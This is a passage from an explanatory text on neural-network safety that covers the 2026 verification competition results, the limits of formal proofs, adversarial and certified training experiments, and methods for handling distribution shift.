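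The networks have since become a standard test for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Five inputs give the state of the aircraft, and each of the five outputs is a score for one possible piece of advice. The system issues the advice with the lowest score. A property could require, for instance, that the system never advise holding course when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to a single network each, which makes 186 combinations to check.

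The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools completed all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds per check, many in less than five seconds. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. The speedup came from better algorithms and faster hardware, including the graphics processors that the leading tools now run on.

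ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to verification because it has only five inputs, all physical quantities, so engineers can describe a dangerous situation directly in numbers. This is much harder for a network that receives a camera image.

### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020, and its results show how far the tools can go beyond ACAS Xu. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and thirteen took part in 2026. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Each question, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit.

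A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it gives no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The penalty discourages guessing, but a tool that was right 95% of the time would still gain points on average, so the rules are much more lenient than a safety standard would be. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each set of instances gets 100, then add up each tool's scores across the sets.

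The main track in 2026 had 24 sets with 3,373 instances in total. α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points and solved 94% of the instances. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound, and adjusts the slopes of the relaxation's straight lines to make the bounds as tight as it can. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points and solved 92%. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 1,814 and 1,726 points, and each solved just under 80%.

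Almost a third of the instances come from SafeNLP, a set of very small sentence classifiers on which the two leading tools solved everything. Without SafeNLP, α,β-CROWN's share falls to 91%. The sets differ a lot:

| Set | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved by the best tool | Refuted by the best tool | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
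| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Vision transformers (small photographs) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5%* |
| CORA (digits and small photographs) | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 84.4% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 39 | 89.0% |
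| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 99.0% |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

*Leaving out one tool, ACT, whose result nobody has been able to check.

A case counts as solved whether the tool finds a proof or a counterexample, so a high share of solved cases doesn't mean that the networks are safe. On the traffic-sign networks, α,β-CROWN showed in 36 of 45 cases that a small change to the image could alter the network's answer, and no tool proved any of the networks robust to such a change.

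A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, which has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers. Those properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. If only one pixel can vary, most neurons stay in the same state and few need splitting. A single-pixel proof gives little information about how the network behaves when fog or a dirty lens affects the whole image.

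The vision transformers are much harder to verify because transformers, the type of network behind current language models, contain operations with more complicated curves than the single bend of a ReLU. To make verification possible, the designers of the set cut the networks down to two or three layers. The resulting networks correctly classify only 59.8% and 62.2% of unaltered images from the CIFAR-10 benchmark. The properties allow each pixel to change by 1/255, one step of brightness in a standard digital image. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200.

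ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties. Results on this set can't confirm that the proofs are correct, because its designers removed images for which they could find a counterexample, leaving few chances to catch a tool that wrongly reports a proof. ACT solved only 24.5% of instances on CIFAR-100 and made ten errors on two other sets. Its perfect score may be genuine, but relying on it would be risky.

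The percentages also depend on how people chose the instances. In the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets, the designers removed images that a basic method could verify, so the tools would do better on a random sample. Another set, ReluSplitter, contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with more neurons that need splitting. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 instances, while PyRAT solved 78%. On a set of 60 instances from networks trained to withstand altered inputs, chosen partly because they were hard to verify, the best tool solved 63%.

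### Proof and testing on the same networks

Some of the competitors rely partly or wholly on testing, so testing can be compared with proof on the same questions. SobolBox relies on testing alone. It samples inputs spread evenly over the permitted set and searches around the most extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it reports that the property holds. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, meaning they can be wrong.

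On ACAS Xu, SobolBox gave the right verdict in 157 of 186 cases and no wrong ones. Across all the sets, the organisers penalised two of its verdicts, both on networks that generate images, and did not penalise 204 verdicts that a property held. Careful testing is therefore often right about networks with only a few inputs. The provers were also right, and they answered all the ACAS Xu questions. When the property held, they typically took a few seconds, while SobolBox took more than a minute.

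Testing does much worse on networks with more inputs. On the SafeNLP networks, which have 30 inputs, SobolBox found 203 of the 662 counterexamples and reported no property as holding. A grid with ten values per input would need 100,000 points for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but $10^{30}$ for SafeNLP, and a network that takes images has thousands of inputs.

Testers can find faults more efficiently by using a network's internal gradients, which show how to change an input to push the output in a chosen direction. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, first runs an attack of this kind and then calculates bounds without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples in the main track, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, the most of any tool. But SuperSimple proved only 544 properties, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. A simple attack can therefore find most of the faults that the best tool finds.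 Full verification is most useful for showing that there are no faults, which an attack can't do however long it runs.

### What a proof leaves out

Two problems that Littlewood and Strigini raised with software proofs in 1993 also apply to neural networks. A proof can contain an error, and it applies to a formal description of the product instead of the product in the real world. They expected better techniques to reduce the first problem but considered the second more fundamental.

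The formal description includes the property to be proved, which may have little to do with the hazard. In one of the competition's sets, a network predicts how to run a power grid, and the properties include limits on the power flowing through each line. Breaking such a limit is close to the actual harm. The MetaRoom properties concern a robot's camera that moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, but a real robot moves much further than that between images. Tools can prove 93 of these 100 properties. SafeNLP includes questions people might ask a medical chatbot. Its designers turned each sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of numbers and drew a box around them. The proof covers everything in the box, but another rewording with the same meaning may lie outside it.

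A proof also doesn't cover inputs outside the stated set. Suppose that engineers prove a network safe in conditions that make up 99% of its operating hours, and that the proved property captures the hazard perfectly. To meet an overall target of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, the network may fail at most $10^{-7}$ times per hour in the remaining conditions. Showing this by testing takes 30 million failure-free hours in those conditions, or about 3,400 years. The proof cuts the required testing by a factor of 100, but what remains is still far too much to carry out.

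Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Agate had 955, because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, and even α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck, PyRAT and three others had none. The count includes missing or invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous than false proofs because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claimed proof is harder to check, and the organisers can usually detect a false one only if another tool finds a counterexample. To catch more errors, the competition includes one set of problems with hidden counterexamples and another made from logic puzzles with known answers. In the long term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

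Even a correct proof may not apply to the network as a computer runs it. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes out as 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001 and the computer rounds it down. Subtracting first gives the correct answer, 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes networks built to detect such differences and change their behaviour according to the computer they run on. These networks misled every verification tool tested in the paper.

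The experiment shows that a proof about exact arithmetic gives no guarantee for the deployed network. It doesn't show that rounding often invalidates proofs about ordinary networks, because the networks in it were designed to deceive. The risk is greatest when the output lies very close to the limit. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted inputs, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required counterexamples to lie strictly within the permitted inputs and checked the outputs on one fixed version of the software. They acknowledge that borderline verdicts could still change on another system. Engineers can reduce the problem by proving a stricter limit than they need, and by repeating the verification on the hardware that will run the network, as the aviation process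 developed by EASA and Daedalean requires.

Winther and Fredriksen consider formal verification attractive because it provides a high level of trust, but not yet practical for networks with many parameters. They prefer to design the surrounding system so that a fault in the network can't cause an accident. Simpler conventional software can then handle the safety function, and engineers can verify that software instead.

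## Experiments on training against worst-case inputs

Verification can reveal that small changes to an image fool a network, but engineers have to change how they train the network to fix the problem. Adversarial training uses the most damaging changes that an attack finds, while certified training uses a proven upper limit on the damage such changes can do. Both methods work well against the changes they target, but they make networks less accurate on ordinary images. Researchers disagree about whether these small changes have much to do with real accidents.

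### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In most experiments the attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by at most ε, the perturbation radius. Researchers call this an ℓ∞ (L-infinity) limit. Colour values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so ε = 8/255 allows a change of up to eight steps in either direction, which is hard to see.

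Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A photograph in the CIFAR-10 benchmark has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Suppose a network simply added them up with weights of +0.01 and −0.01. An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight by 8/255, and lowers every other value by the same amount, shifts the sum by

$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

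Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by about 0.02. Real networks are more complicated, but they respond to small input changes much like a weighted sum does.

An attacker can use projected gradient descent (PGD) to find a damaging change. The attacker calculates how the network's loss depends on each colour value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls any value that is now more than ε from its original back to that limit. Repeating this ten or more times usually makes an ordinary network give a wrong answer.

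### Adversarial training

Where standard training minimises the average loss, adversarial training looks for weights $w$ that minimise the average of the worst losses within ε:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(h_w(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\bigr).$$

The inner part searches for the change $\delta$ to image $x_i$ that increases the network's loss the most. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Since the new weights have new weaknesses, the search starts again at every training step. With a ten-step attack, each update takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one.

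The search may miss the worst change, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst loss. The same problem affects robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still gets right under a specified attack, because a better attack might lower it. Some early defences looked strong only because they made the gradients useless to the attacker, and they failed against attacks that worked around this. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, was set up because more than 3,000 papers had left it unclear which defences worked. It tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence.

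### Certified training

Certified training replaces the attack with a calculation that can't underestimate the damage. It usually relies on interval bound propagation, the method that passes lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer. The result is an upper bound on the worst loss, so the three quantities are always in this order:

$$\text{loss under the attack}\ \le\ \text{worst loss within } \varepsilon\ \le\ \text{loss from the bounds}.$$

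In the two-neuron network from the earlier verification example, the output could never exceed 0.2, but the intervals gave a limit of 0.4. Certified training would lower the 0.4 limit. This makes the network easier to verify, but it also rules out many weights that are safe and accurate but can't be proved safe using intervals.

Tighter bounds would seem to be the obvious remedy, but networks trained with them usually come out worse. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite an explanation: tighter bounds change more abruptly as the weights change, which makes the training harder. The best recent methods instead mix the two losses. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

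$$\alpha\times(\text{loss from the bounds}) + (1-\alpha)\times(\text{loss under the attack}).$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes a network easier to verify but usually less accurate. After training, a branch-and-bound tool tries to prove for each test image that no change within ε makes the network misclassify it. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which it succeeds.

### Randomised smoothing

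Randomised smoothing gives a different kind of certificate and needs no access to the network's inner workings. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and lets the network classify them all. It then gives the most common answer. The noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily, so the vote can't change abruptly between them. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class has a share of at least $p$ of all possible votes, no change of length less than

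$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and length means ordinary Euclidean distance, called ℓ2. With $\sigma=0.5$, a 90% share gives a radius of 0.64 and a 99% share gives 1.16. Because the system estimates $p$ from a sample, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

Smoothing works with large networks, but more noise makes images harder to recognise. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports CIFAR-10 results for basic smoothing. With noise of 0.25, accuracy on unaltered images is 75.3%, and certified accuracy is 43.4% at a radius of 0.5 and zero at 1.0. Increasing the noise to 0.5 lowers accuracy on unaltered images to 65.2% but raises certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 to 23.2%. A radius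 of 0.5 is small, equal to little more than two brightness steps per colour value when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. Smoothing also needs many passes through the network to classify one image, while an ordinary system needs only one.

### The same network, trained in different ways

Three groups published experiments in 2026 on the same seven-layer network, which makes their results easier to compare. Two of the groups tried to give a certified network some of the accuracy of an adversarially trained one through distillation, in which a "student" network learns partly by imitating a "teacher". In CC-Dist, the method from De Palma's *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the student minimises a certified loss while imitating the teacher's second-to-last layer. In AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, the student receives attacked images and learns to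 match the teacher's output probabilities on clean ones.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, the third group, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), tuned the settings of existing methods more thoroughly. The table includes their results for MTL-IBP and interval bounds without attacks. The adversarial and CC-Dist rows come from De Palma. The rows for AD-CERT and "imitation on clean images" come from Melis and colleagues. For the latter, they trained a student to imitate an adversarially trained teacher without showing the student any attacked images. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of slightly larger photographs. ImageNet64 has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images.

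| Data and ε | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Imitation on clean images | 89.9 | 30.7 | – |
| | Adversarial | 88.2 | 73.3 | 1.2* |
| | CC-Dist | 81.6 | 70.7 | 64.6 |
| | AD-CERT | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| | MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.9 | – | 64.5 |
| | Interval bounds, retuned | 69.2 | – | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imitation on clean images | 81.3 | 0.5 | – |
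| | Adversarial | 78.2 | 41.6 | 0.0* |
| | CC-Dist | 55.1 | 36.8 | 35.5 |
| | AD-CERT | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| | MTL-IBP, retuned | 54.2 | – | 35.3 |
| | Interval bounds, retuned | 51.0 | – | 35.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 47.2 | 34.2 | 17.4* |
| | CC-Dist | 43.8 | 32.3 | 27.9 |
| | AD-CERT | 40.1 | 31.1 | 28.2 |
| | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.8 | – | 30.7 |
| | Interval bounds, retuned | 32.1 | – | 21.6 |
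| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Adversarial | 40.3 | 25.3 | 0.0* |
| | CC-Dist | 28.2 | 17.9 | 14.0 |

*On the first 500 test images only. On the same 500 images, CC-Dist scored 64.4, 35.8, 32.6 and 5.6.

None of the three groups reports results for a network with standard training. The closest comparison is a student trained to imitate a teacher on clean images, which if anything has an advantage over standard training because the teacher is robust. At 8/255, the student kept its accuracy on clean images but classified almost no images correctly under attack, while its teacher still classified 42.5% correctly. The WideResNet-28-10, a much larger network with standard training, classifies about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and practically none under this attack. When Melis and colleagues trained the same student on attacked images instead, its robust accuracy rose to 41.6%, so the gain comes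 from the attacks used in training. At 2/255, imitation alone achieved 30.7%, so part of the robustness to very small changes can come without training on attacked images.

Certified training doesn't improve on adversarial training in the same way. At 8/255, CC-Dist has 23 points less clean accuracy than the adversarially trained teacher and about 5 points less robust accuracy. But certified training lets us measure a network's robustness more precisely. A network's true accuracy under the worst changes lies between its certified accuracy and its robust accuracy. For CC-Dist at 8/255, that range is narrow, from 35.5% to 36.8%. For the adversarially trained network, the attack gives an upper limit of 41.6%, but the verifier could not prove any of the first 500 images safe. The adversarially trained network is probably more robust than CC-Dist, but nobody can currently prove it.

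Training for certified accuracy sacrifices less at smaller radii. At 2/255, CC-Dist loses 7 points of clean accuracy and 3 points of robust accuracy. De Palma repeated this experiment six times with and without the teacher. On average, the teacher raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. In a separate test with a teacher that had only standard training, certified accuracy was 62.5%, lower than with no teacher, so the teacher has to be robust as well as accurate.

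### How much of the progress is tuning

Each of these methods has many settings, such as the weight $\alpha$, the learning rate and the strength of the attack. Researchers usually publish results for one combination of settings that compares well with earlier work. Since a method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, results from a single combination are weak evidence of which method is better overall.

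Kaulen and colleagues therefore looked for the best available combinations of clean and certified accuracy. For each method and benchmark, they ran 300 automated trials, a search about as large as the one earlier researchers had used to find a single combination. Their results beat the published ones in nearly every case, often with an old method.

In an earlier benchmark at ε = 2/255, CROWN-IBP, from 2020, had a clean accuracy of 67.6% and a certified accuracy of 57.1%, compared with 78.8% and 64.4% for the newer MTL-IBP. After Kaulen and colleagues retuned both methods, CROWN-IBP reached 76.3% and 60.9%, and MTL-IBP 79.9% and 64.5%. MTL-IBP's lead shrank from 11.2 to 3.5 points in clean accuracy and from 7.3 to 3.6 points in certified accuracy. Tuning therefore accounted for about two-thirds of its apparent lead in clean accuracy and about half of its apparent lead in certified accuracy.

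At radius 8/255 there has been little progress. When well tuned, the basic interval method from 2018 matches the certified accuracy of methods developed years later, which are only a few points more accurate on clean images. Changing the architecture has helped more. SortNet, built so that its output can never change by more than its input does, has 40.4% certified accuracy and about the same clean accuracy as CC-Dist.

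Comparisons between laboratories are also unreliable. Melis and colleagues reran CC-Dist using their own software and teacher, and the settings they used for AD-CERT. They measured a certified accuracy of 59.8% at 2/255, compared with 64.6% in De Palma's original. That difference is larger than the one between any two of the leading methods in the table, though they acknowledge that more tuning might reduce it.

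Published certified accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by looking at results on the test images. De Palma's and Kaulen's groups both did this, so their winning settings may owe part of their success to luck on those images. When Kaulen's group chose settings on a separate fifth of the training images instead, the CIFAR-10 results were consistently worse at 2/255 and nearly always worse at 8/255, though training on fewer images may explain some of the drop. This doesn't threaten the comparison with adversarially trained networks at 2/255, where the difference in certified accuracy is more than 60 points.

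### What scale and extra data contributed

The seven-layer network is small because larger ones are hard to verify. Adversarial training alone can use much larger networks, and these give the best results. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 models from RobustBench. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 is a WideResNet-94-16 with an addition called MeanSparse. It has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3%. None of the 186 models dates from after 2024, so this record was at least a year and a half old by July 2026.

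Before that, robust accuracy on this benchmark rose steadily, from 44% to 71% in six years, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023). Larger networks, more computing power and extra training images all contributed, but their effects are hard to separate because record-breaking teams usually changed several at once.

The effect of extra data is the easiest to isolate. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 with and without additional images. The extra data raised its robust accuracy from 57.2% to 65.9% and its clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1%. Later teams instead got their extra images from generative models, which can produce any number of them.

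*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used 238 training runs to derive formulas for how robustness depends on network size and on the number and quality of synthetic images. The previous record holder was too large for the computing power spent on it, and a better-balanced network matched its robustness with 20% less computation. One network, trained only on synthetic images, each shown once, beat a record that had relied on real images. But the formulas predict that current methods would need thousands of years on a leading supercomputer to match human robustness. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that extra computing power improves adversarial training less than standard training, and that some of the leading results were hard to reproduce exactly.

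### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Robust networks usually do worse on clean images. Bunzel compared each model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design and found an average accuracy loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. About half of the 186 models had no exact match, so Bunzel used a related design. The ImageNet comparisons all used exact matches, and restricting the CIFAR-10 comparison to exact matches gives a similar loss of 7.9 points.

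Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some kinds of data this loss is unavoidable. They constructed a problem in which a network has to guess a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It receives one strong feature and many weak ones:

- The strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, and $-y$ otherwise.
- Each of the $d$ weak features follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is a small number.

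With $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, guessing from one weak feature is right about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An accurate network will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the centre of every weak feature from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, so the average of the weak features points to the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The change is far too small to flip the strong feature, so a network that uses only that feature isn't affected, but such a network is right only 95% of the time even without an attack.

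No cleverer network can avoid the dilemma. If a network's clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy against an attacker who can change each feature by $2\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p=0.95$, a network with 99% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. When an input's strong feature is right, the attack makes its weak features point the wrong way, so it looks exactly like an ordinary input with the opposite label whose strong feature is wrong. Ordinary inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data. Because the network makes errors on at most 1% of the data, it must classify at least four-fifths of these inputs according to their weak features. It will do the same under attack, so it will correctly classify at most a fifth of the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is right.

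The theorem shows that a trade-off can exist, but not whether it exists for photographs. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between images of different classes in common benchmarks. In CIFAR-10, the closest two images from different classes differ by about 0.21 in at least one colour value, while an attacker limited to 8/255 can change each value by only about 0.03. There must therefore be a function that classifies every image correctly, even after any permitted change. This suggests that the loss of accuracy comes from the training methods and limited data rather than the images themselves. However, it doesn't show that anyone can find such a function from 50,000 training images.

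In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) suggested that one reason robust classifiers are hard to train is that they need more data. They described a simple problem in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. This fits the experiment by Gowal and colleagues, where extra images raised both clean and robust accuracy. Better training has a similar effect, since De Palma's teachers and Kaulen and colleagues' tuning often improved both clean and certified accuracy.

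Training against worst-case inputs still lowers accuracy on clean inputs, though by less than it used to. The best clean accuracy among Bunzel's 98 robust CIFAR-10 models is 95.2%, from a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5%. Among the robust CIFAR-10 models with an exact ordinary match, the smallest drop is 2.2 points. These comparisons may understate the drop, because many of the robust models had extra training data that their ordinary counterparts didn't.

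### When the gains are worth having

Whether adversarial training reduces errors overall depends on how often attacks occur. On average, Bunzel's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models classify 53.4% of attacked images correctly but lose 7.6 points of accuracy on clean ones. If an ordinary network fails on every attacked image, the adversarially trained models make fewer total errors only when more than about one image in eight is attacked. That rate would be unusual for a road vehicle but perhaps not for a filter that spammers try to evade. If an error under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, because the attacker chooses when to strike, the threshold drops to about one image in 700.

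Certified training is harder to justify on these terms, because it loses more clean accuracy and doesn't raise robust accuracy. It makes sense where someone needs a proof and the permitted changes are very small. Computing the proof also takes a long time. De Palma estimates that verifying CC-Dist on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 takes about 30 hours on one graphics processor, and the 50,000 ImageNet64 images take about two weeks. A shorter time limit per image saves a lot of time. When Kaulen and colleagues cut theirs from 1,000 seconds to 100, the total for one method fell from 1,311 hours to 208, and the same settings still came out best.

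A network trained against one kind of change may remain weak against another. Training with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 prepares a network for slight changes to every pixel. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 can instead change a single colour value by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. RobustBench keeps separate rankings for the two. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, applies three kinds of limit to ten models from the ℓ∞ leaderboard, on the grounds that testing with only one kind can hide a model's worst failures. Defenders therefore need to know roughly what an attacker will do, or train against several kinds of change at once.

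The most basic objection is that accidents rarely involve changes like these. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that real attackers seldom need to keep their changes invisible. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. When nobody is attacking, a camera image won't contain the one pattern, out of an astronomically large number, that does the most damage. Defenders of the research reply that attackers do alter digital files directly, to evade malware detectors, for instance, and that robust networks are useful in other ways. RobustBench lists transfer to new tasks, easier interpretation and resistance to unforeseen changes among the reported benefits.

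The standard experiments can't settle whether safety-specific methods work better, because they don't weight errors by harm, and errors on CIFAR-10 are harmless. Adversarial training is designed like a safety-specific method and makes networks more robust than standard training does, but only to input changes within the chosen limit. Whether it prevents harm depends on how well that limit describes the inputs that lead to accidents.

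## Experiments on ordinary changes in the input data

Networks also make more errors, even without an attack, when conditions change between training and use. For example, a new hospital may stain its tissue samples differently, or a car may drive in snow for the first time. Researchers call this a distribution shift and have developed specialised training methods to handle it. In large comparisons, these methods have seldom done much better than well-tuned standard training, while more varied training data often has. The case for specialised methods is stronger when the errors are concentrated in a rare group.

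### How the specialised methods change training

Domain generalisation algorithms use training data from several known sources, called domains, to prepare a network for a source it has never seen. With data from four hospitals, standard training would pool all the examples and minimise the average loss. Many domain generalisation algorithms add a penalty:

$$\text{average loss}+\lambda\times\text{difference between domains},$$

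where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. CORAL compares the averages and correlations of the network's features, the numbers it computes from an image before its last layer. DANN trains a second network to guess from the features which hospital an image came from, and trains the main network to make that guess fail. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same last layer works best in every domain. These methods all assume that whatever stays the same across four hospitals will also stay the same in a fifth.

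Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average with a worst case. If $L_g(h)$ is the average loss of network $h$ on group $g$, the method looks for the network that achieves

$$\min_{h}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(h).$$

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies this to patients who have had different combinations of medical tests. Doctors may order other combinations in future, so the method is designed for the least favourable mix of patients, which always consists entirely of the group on which the model performs worst.

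Suppose 90% of patients belong to a group with a loss of 0.1 and the other 10% to a group with a loss of 0.9. The average loss is 0.18. A change to the network that raises the first group's loss to 0.2 and lowers the second's to 0.5 would increase the average to 0.23, so standard training would not make it. Group DRO would, because the worst group's loss falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

Corruption-based augmentation still minimizes the average loss but distorts the training images. Examples include AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix, which uses fractals. Training on distorted images is meant to prepare a network for real changes such as fog or a different camera.

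Of these methods, only group DRO passes the form test, because it targets a worst case. The others are specialised for new conditions, but nothing in them refers to harm.

### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of domain generalisation algorithms, usually each tested with its own choice of networks and settings. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared eight of them with standard training under identical conditions, using DomainBed, a test suite of seven image datasets. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and TerraIncognita contains photographs of animals taken by automatic cameras in four places. The researchers held out one domain, such as sketches, trained on the rest and measured accuracy on the held-out domain, repeating this for every domain. They tried 20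 random combinations of settings for each method. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all.

| Training method | Average of seven datasets (%) | PACS (%) | TerraIncognita (%) | DomainNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.0 | 85.7 | 47.2 | 41.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 86.0 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Mixup between domains | 67.1 | 84.3 | 48.9 | 39.6 |
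| IRM | 66.0 | 84.4 | 47.9 | 35.7 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 84.1 | 47.0 | 33.7 |

The best specialised method was only 0.2 points ahead of standard training on average. Group DRO was 1.5 points behind, mostly because of its results on DomainNet. Standard training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. They suspected that this was due to their larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, all of which are generic methods.

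Tuning is unusually difficult here because engineers have no examples from the new conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz normally chose settings using held-out images from the training domains. With settings chosen this way, IRM scored 51.8% and standard training 52.0% on a dataset of digits whose colour is a misleading clue to the label. When they chose settings using images from the hidden domain, IRM reached 70.2% and standard training 58.5%. IRM could produce a much better network, but engineers would have needed data from the new conditions to identify it.

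*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) offers a reason for the disappointing results. Many of the algorithms make features similar across the training domains, but this similarity does not extend to unseen domains.

### Effective robustness

A more accurate network usually does better under a shift too, so a gain under the shift may only reflect a better network. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two. They plotted the accuracy of many ordinary models before and after a shift and fitted a trend $\beta$, which predicts accuracy under the shift from ordinary accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

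$$\rho=\text{accuracy under shift}-\beta(\text{ordinary accuracy}).$$

Suppose the trend predicts 60% under the shift for a model with 75% ordinary accuracy, and 68% for a model with 82%.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Predicted under shift | Actual under shift | Effective robustness | Errors per 1,000 shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 400 |
| Specialised | 75% | 60% | 63% | +3 points | 370 |
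| Larger generic | 82% | 68% | 68% | 0 | 320 |

The specialised model passes the effect test because it handles the shift better than its general ability would predict. The larger model fails the test but makes 50 fewer errors. It is the better choice for a buyer who can afford it, unless its errors are more dangerous, which neither accuracy nor effective robustness measures. The buyer could also try the specialised training on the larger model.

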